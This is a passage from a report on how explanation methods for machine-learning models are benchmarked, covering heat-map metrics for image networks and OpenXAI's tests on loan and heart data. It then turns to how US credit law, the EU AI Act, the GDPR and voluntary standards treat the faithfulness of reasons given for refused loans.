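The choice of metrics also affects how well other methods appear to perform. Klein and colleagues found that SmoothGrad and VarGrad brought no substantial gain in faithfulness. Hooker and colleagues had found VarGrad far better than random removal, but they retrained the network after removing pixels, and none of LATEC's 20 metrics involves retraining.

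LATEC compares methods with each other and leaves out planted features, so even its leading methods could misidentify what a network uses. The researchers chose the methods' settings by looking at the heat maps, which kept them from tuning a method to the metrics but may have favoured settings that produced plausible maps. When they varied the settings of the five leading methods, those methods still performed well.

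### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Much of the early evidence about heat maps comes from convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring regions of an image. Vision transformers divide the image into patches and use attention to combine information from distant ones. Klein and colleagues found that rankings of explanation methods were usually similar for both architectures, except for LRP and the Grad-CAM family.

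In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of transformers and got a less reassuring result. They applied up to 13 methods to eight networks, using the same 1,000 photographs. One of their metrics, the Pointing Game, measures how often the highest-scored pixel lies in a rectangle around the object. They ranked the methods on each network by this metric, and the rank correlation averaged 0.35 across all pairs of networks. It was 0.17 between ResNet-50, the only purely convolutional network, and EfficientViT-B2, which uses a simplified form of attention.

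Grad-CAM hit the rectangle in 98% of photographs with ResNet-50 but in only 55% with EfficientViT-B2. A random pixel would hit it in about 61%, because the rectangles are large. A developer who chose Grad-CAM for EfficientViT-B2 because it had worked on ResNet-50 would have located objects less reliably than by picking pixels at random.

The correlation of 0.35 is still a poor summary of how well rankings carry over. Eight of the eleven methods tested on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92, so chance could decide their order and lower the correlation. The Pointing Game also measures whether a map marks the object, but a faithful map should miss the object if the network relies on the background. LATEC left out metrics of this kind, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ in size as well as design, so they can't attribute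 every difference in the results to design.

The results changed again under a stricter metric, the share of the total score that falls inside the object's exact outline. Grad-CAM's result on one transformer, Swin-B, fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.51, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any network. On ResNet-50, VarGrad now tied with Grad-CAM at 0.58.

The two benchmarks do conflict on Max-Sensitivity, a stability metric like the one Kowsar and colleagues used. In LATEC's image results, Integrated Gradients ranked first for stability and Grad-CAM ranked 12th. In the newer comparison, Grad-CAM was more stable than Integrated Gradients on six of the eight networks. The networks and settings differed, but the units of the scores may also matter. If the metric uses raw differences between scores, dividing every score by 100 makes a method appear 100 times as stable. Nishankar and colleagues removed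 this effect by rescaling every map from 0 to 1, which also discards the signs. They used the Quantus implementation, and they note that researchers with access to the same software still publish conflicting results because they choose different baselines, data and thresholds.

### Testing a metric

To test a metric, a researcher needs explanations that she already knows are good or bad. If she uses a second metric to identify them, she has to test that metric too, and so on without end.

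Agreement among metrics doesn't show that they are reliable. LATEC's three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly because they all treat each pixel separately. Klein and colleagues distrust them because this gives a few scattered pixels a better score than one compact region, although most people would find the region easier to understand.

Random scores are a better starting point for testing a metric. Nobody believes that scores drawn without looking at the model are faithful, so a faithfulness metric should score a good explanation above them. This check doesn't require agreement on what the best explanation is. Neither does comparison with a random pixel in the Pointing Game, which showed that 0.61 is not a good result.

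Finding an explanation that is known to be good is harder. OpenXAI uses logistic regression for this, because anyone can read its coefficients. Its developers compute the correlation between the ranking of the coefficients and that of each method's scores. They also use two metrics that don't require a known answer. PGI, the prediction gap on important features, adds a little noise to the top $k$ features and measures the average change in output:

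$$\text{PGI} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\, |f(x) - f(x')| \,\big]$$

PGU does the same with all the other features. A good explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU. The table compares these metrics with the known answer on home-equity loan data and heart study data.

| Scores from | Loans: correlation with coefficients | Loans: PGI | Loans: PGU | Heart: correlation with coefficients | Heart: PGI | Heart: PGU |
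|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.01 | 0.130 | 0.123 | −0.01 | 0.025 | 0.086 |
| SHAP | 0.38 | 0.136 | 0.121 | 0.21 | 0.029 | 0.089 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.156 | 0.99 | 0.042 | 0.074 |
| Plain gradient | 1.00 | 0.131 | 0.129 | 1.00 | 0.042 | 0.074 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.177 | 0.054 | 1.00 | 0.042 | 0.074 |

On the loan data, LIME ranked the features almost exactly as the coefficients do, but random numbers did better on both PGI and PGU. Plain gradient and SmoothGrad both matched the coefficients' ranking perfectly, so they should have selected the same features and got nearly the same PGI, but their values were 0.131 and 0.177. The software may have handled positive and negative scores inconsistently when it selected the top features. In the heart results, which Agarwal and colleagues added later, methods that match the coefficients get the same values and do better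 than random numbers on both metrics.

This comparison exposed a probable fault without requiring an agreed definition of faithfulness. It also shows that a metric can pass on one dataset and fail on another, so researchers should include random scores every time they use a metric.

Using the model's coefficients as the known answer favors gradient methods. In a logistic regression, the slope with respect to each feature is its coefficient times a factor that all features share. Gradient methods therefore reproduce the ranking of the coefficients exactly, as does OpenXAI's version of Integrated Gradients. SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the feature's distance from a reference value, so it scores poorly even if the software computes it perfectly. In the earlier loan example, the applicant's list would score higher on OpenXAI than the auditor's. PGI also favors methods that rank this model's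 features by slope, because it changes features by similar small amounts. Its agreement with the coefficients on the heart data is therefore good evidence that the software works, but not that SHAP is wrong.

OpenXAI also generates artificial data in which the important features are known. The data form ten well-separated clusters, each with its own features and weights that determine the labels. Agarwal and colleagues write that any accurate model trained on such data will use the right features, but their proof covers only the most accurate model possible. Their logistic regression, which was 82% accurate, has one set of coefficients and can't reproduce ten different sets of weights. It is safer to check which features the trained model uses, as experiments with planted features do, than to assume it uses the ones that determine the labels.

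Cases with known answers can therefore validate a metric without relying on another metric, but only for the question they answer. A model with readable coefficients can test whether a metric gives a high score to the correct ranking by slope, and a dominant planted token can test whether it gives a high score to an explanation that identifies the main cause of a label. Neither shows that the metric will work on a network with millions of parameters and many weak, interacting influences. A metric can also beat the random control and still fail to distinguish a good explanation from a mediocre one.

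### One benchmark or a test for each use

There is a strong practical case for a common benchmark. Researchers who choose their own data, settings and metrics can find a combination in which their new method performs best, as the separate wins reported for the language-model methods suggest. A fixed benchmark makes this harder, saves work and lets other people find errors like the one in the loan results. Both Klein et al. and Agarwal et al. want shared benchmarks for these reasons.

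A fixed benchmark encourages developers to optimise for it. Dembinsky and colleagues warn of this for explanation methods that already use a metric as their objective, since a good result on that metric is no longer independent evidence. A common ranking also has to use one meaning of importance or average over several. If a method is excellent at estimating how sensitive the output is to each input but poor at dividing the output among the inputs, its average rank doesn't show how well it does either task.

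Several of the researchers in earlier sections therefore start from how an explanation will be used. Krishna and colleagues would define the explanation's goal before choosing a method, Bilodeau and colleagues would turn the user's question into a precise test, and Guo and colleagues would measure the improvement in a particular decision. A test built this way can answer the user's question, but the result may not apply to anyone else. A company that designs its own test can also make it easy to pass.

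Dembinsky and colleagues take a position between the two. They hope for a widely accepted set of standards, but advise practitioners to choose the property that matters to them, apply several complementary metrics for it and compare the results with random scores. Nishankar and colleagues also want a common procedure, with separate results for each kind of network and each property. OpenXAI's sortable leaderboards similarly leave the final choice to the user.

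Sharing the materials without agreeing on one overall score would keep most of the advantages of both approaches. Researchers could use the same data, trained models, settings and random controls, and report the results on every metric along with what each one measures. An auditor who needs to know how a loan model's output is divided among its inputs could then ignore the slope-based metrics, while an applicant's adviser could use only those. Both would still have to check the method on the lender's own model, because Grad-CAM's results on ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 show that a method that does well on one model may not do well on another.

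## What laws and standards bodies ask of an explanation

American law already requires lenders to explain why they refuse credit, although researchers have not agreed on a benchmark for explanations. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must state the principal reasons in an adverse action notice. Congress introduced this duty in 1976, when lenders used simple scorecards, and it applies equally to lenders that use neural networks. If any law contained a test of whether an explanation is right, this would be a likely one.

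### The reasons for a refused loan

The detailed rules are in *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act. The reasons in a notice must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not omit any principal reason. Together, these rules in effect require faithfulness. But the notice doesn't have to say how a factor hurt the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The comment doesn't set a number of reasons, though it advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

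The nearest thing to a test is a pair of example methods for choosing the reasons. Both look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average of applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average of all applicants. The two can disagree, as in this invented scorecard:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those at or just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
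|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 25 | 28 |

Compared with applicants near the pass mark, this applicant is 15 points short on payment history and 20 short on residence, so residence comes first. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 30 and 23, so payment history comes first. Both rankings comply, and the lender may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either example. The comment gives no measure of similarity, so a lender can't tell from it whether, for instance, two notices that share three of their four reasons are similar enough.

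For a scorecard, an additive model that sums the points for each factor, this leaves only the comparison group to choose. With that group as the baseline, every complete and linear attribution method gives the same shortfalls with the signs reversed. A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so the lender first has to divide the output among factors that interact, and the comment doesn't explain how.

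### A bank's procedure and the test it implies

Vijayan Nair and others at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to do this in 2022, and the company later applied to patent it. Shanklin and colleagues use the procedure as a case study.

1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile, a set of values that the model would approve.
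3. Express the model's predicted probability of default $p$ as log-odds, $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and divide the difference in $s$ between the applicant and the reference among the factors. The division uses Baseline Shapley (B-Shap), which is the Shapley value with absent factors set to their reference values.
4. Name the $k$ factors with the largest contributions.

This is a method for choosing reasons, and it doesn't include a test of whether they are right. Shanklin and colleagues therefore worked out which faithfulness test would rank notices in the same order. Let $N$ be the set of $k$ factors in a notice, and let $x_{\setminus G}$ be the application after a group of factors $G$ has taken the reference values. The score of the notice is

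$$\operatorname{Corr}_{G}\left( s(x) - s(x_{\setminus G}),\; \frac{|N \cap G|}{k} \right)$$

The first quantity is how far the log-odds fall when the factors in $G$ change, and the second is the share of the notice's reasons that are in $G$. A notice scores well if larger falls tend to occur when more of its reasons change. With $m$ factors in all, the test draws $G$ with a probability proportional to

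$$\frac{1}{\binom{m}{|G|}\,|G|\,(m-|G|)}$$

which are the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of equal length, this correlation gives exactly the same ranking as the average B-Shap contribution of the factors named.

The bank's notice therefore always scores highest among notices of its length. The formula helps show what the procedure assumes, but it provides no independent evidence for the procedure. A top score shows only that the bank computed its contributions correctly.

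An example from the same paper shows what the procedure can miss. A short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency, meaning late payments, adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. B-Shap splits the joint effect, so credit history and utilisation get 2 each, and a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Three of the possible notices compare as follows:

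| Reasons named | Average contribution | Score on the implied test | Fall in log-odds if both factors change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 2.75 | 0.69 | 5.5 |
| Credit history, delinquency | 2.5 | 0.60 | 7 |
| Credit history, utilisation | 2 | 0.43 | 4 |

The last column shows comprehensiveness, the removal test, applied to the log-odds. It ranks the second notice above the first, the reverse of the implied test. Changing either credit history or utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than changing either factor the bank would name. If the utilisation figure were a mistake in the applicant's credit record, the bank's notice would give her no reason to check it.

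### What credit law settles and what it leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the law gives good reason to choose a reference profile close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and Congress also meant notices to show applicants where they fell short. The regulator's first example method makes the same comparison. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, though Nair and his co-authors illustrated the procedure with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every input.

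The argument is persuasive as a recommendation, but the law doesn't require this choice. The regulator's second example compares the applicant with everyone who applied, including people far above the threshold and people the lender refused. A lender that chose a different reference could cite that example.

The law gives even less guidance on interactions. Splitting a joint effect avoids counting it twice, which is sensible if the principal reasons are the factors responsible for the largest shares of the difference, but the official interpretation doesn't define them that way. A ranking of what each change would achieve would be more useful to an applicant who wants to correct an error or improve her chances. But that ranking fails when the model applies a single penalty if either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, fixing only one doesn't remove the penalty, so neither factor would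 appear on the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open and don't try to justify the use of a correlation. Their formula also compares only notices of equal length, so a lender can't use it to decide whether to name two reasons or four.

The notices are also meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their grounds. This is a reason to require accuracy, since a lender could otherwise hide a forbidden ground behind a harmless one. It also makes it more important how the bank's ranking handles interactions between factors. If the model used utilisation only in combination with a proxy for national origin, the ranking could leave the proxy off the notice even though removing the proxy from the model would eliminate the whole effect.

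### The regulator's guidance since 2022

In 2022, the CFPB issued a circular confirming that lenders must give specific reasons even if they rely on complex algorithms. The bureau withdrew it on 12 May 2025, along with a later circular on the sample forms for notices (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, though the bureau said the withdrawals were not necessarily final (SBA Office of Advocacy, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*).

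The duty remains, because the circulars only explained it. Shanklin and colleagues note that the Act's requirements and the official interpretation were unaffected. Amendments to Regulation B that took effect on 21 July 2026 end liability under the regulation for neutral practices that merely have a worse effect on a protected group, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. They leave the notice requirement in place. Two days later, the bureau updated its instructions to examiners, which still include a module on models, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Updates ECOA Baseline Review Procedures*.

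The bureau may have issued newer guidance. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column by the head of a company that sells risk-management services to lenders, reports that the bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" in May 2026. Liput may have confused it with the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, which has a very similar number and message. Even as he describes it, the circular tells lenders to give specific and accurate reasons but does not tell them how to measure accuracy.

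### The European right to an explanation

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. The decision must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one.

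The article sets no measure of accuracy and may not even require an attribution. A bank might describe the system's role by saying that a loan officer considered its score alongside the applicant's income and existing debts. That description could be true and understandable without explaining why the score was low.

The starting date is also debatable. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, which had a general starting date of 2 August 2026, so an applicant could claim that the right already exists. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and a lender could reply that its system does not count as one until the postponed rules apply. An applicant would have a stronger claim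 from December 2027.

Until then, she can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company believed that the information contained trade secrets, it had to submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much she could see.

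The words "actually applied" again require faithfulness without specifying a measure of it. But the court also said it might be sufficient to tell a person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation is unusually easy to test, because anyone with access to the model can change the data and run the model again. In the example with four factors, it is true that lower utilisation alone would reduce the log-odds by 4, and once the new value is specified, the statement needs no baseline or rule for sharing joint effects. However, the court did not say which changes an explanation has to cover, so a company could describe one that would have made little difference and omit one that would have reversed the decision.

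### Voluntary standards

Standards bodies can be more technical than legislators, but neither of the two best-known documents on explanations provides an agreed test for explanation methods. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. A system should give reasons for its outputs, the reasons should be understandable to their recipients, they should correctly reflect how the system reached the output, and the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for. The third principle, which NIST calls explanation accuracy, is close to faithfulness. NIST distinguishes it from decision accuracy, which has established measures, and acknowledges that researchers are still developing measures for explanations. The principles set no threshold for systems to meet.

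ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification from 2025, gives guidance on explainability to organisations that build or use AI. It describes explanation methods and relates them to the objectives of different groups, such as users and policymakers. This can help a company choose a suitable kind of explanation, but the specification's stated scope does not include showing that a method's output is correct for a particular model.

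### Who chooses the test

Without a prescribed test, the party that gives the explanation can choose both the method and the metric. A lender that preferred to name delinquency and inquiries could use B-Shap and cite the correlation metric, on which B-Shap always scores best. One that preferred to name credit history and delinquency could cite comprehensiveness instead. Either lender could call its notice faithful and support the claim with a published metric.

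Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, warn that developers can also adjust a metric's settings until they get the result they want. They argue that the lack of standard metrics makes it hard to ensure compliance with the EU's AI Act, and call for researchers, companies and regulators to develop benchmarks for each sector. Even without bad faith, a bank's analysts could pick the best-documented method and the metric that comes with it, much as the practitioners in the surveys did.

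The choice has limits. American lenders may name only factors that their model scored, so inventing a reason would break the law whatever metric was used. An examiner or a court could also reject a method later. But an applicant who suspects that her notice is wrong usually can't run the model, and she has no official measure to hold the lender to.

Prescribing a metric now would also cause problems, because it would fix a choice that researchers haven't settled. If regulators had required comprehensiveness, lenders would have had to favour methods based on deletion, even when deletion gives every factor a score of zero. If they had required Shapley values, the notice that conceals the utilisation error would be the legally correct one. Lenders would start optimising for the official metric, and a rule is much harder to replace than a research toolkit. Shanklin and colleagues argue that different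 uses can justify different tests, which supports this caution.

This is a strong argument against one metric for all explanations, but a weaker one against more specific rules for a single kind of notice. The CFPB's official interpretation already describes two methods lenders can use for scorecards and allows others. The bureau could add an example for models with interacting factors and say how many reasons two notices must share to count as substantially similar. It could also require lenders to record the reference profile they used and how they treated joint effects. An examiner could then repeat the calculation and check whether another defensible choice would have changed the reasons on the notice.
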